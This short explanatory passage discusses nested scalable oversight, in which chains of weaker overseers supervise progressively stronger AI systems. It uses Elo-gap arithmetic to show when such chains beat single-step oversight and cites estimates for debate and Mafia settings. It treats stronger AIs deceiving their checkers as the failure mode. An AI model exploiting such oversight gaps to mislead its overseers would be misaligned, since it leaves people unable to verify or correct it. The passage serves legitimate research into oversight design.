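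Another proposal is a chain in which people supervise a slightly stronger AI, which then supervises a stronger one, and so on. The chain works only if every step succeeds. Suppose the last AI is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, and checking is as hard as misleading for two equally capable players. A single step then succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 24% of the time, but both succeed only 6% of the time, so the chain is less likely to work than the single step.

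If checkers have a 400-point advantage over equally capable deceivers, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps succeed 58%. A chain therefore helps only if checking is already easier than deceiving, which depends on the kind of work. For a 400-point gap in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated that the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and 13.5% in Mafia, with lower rates for larger gaps.
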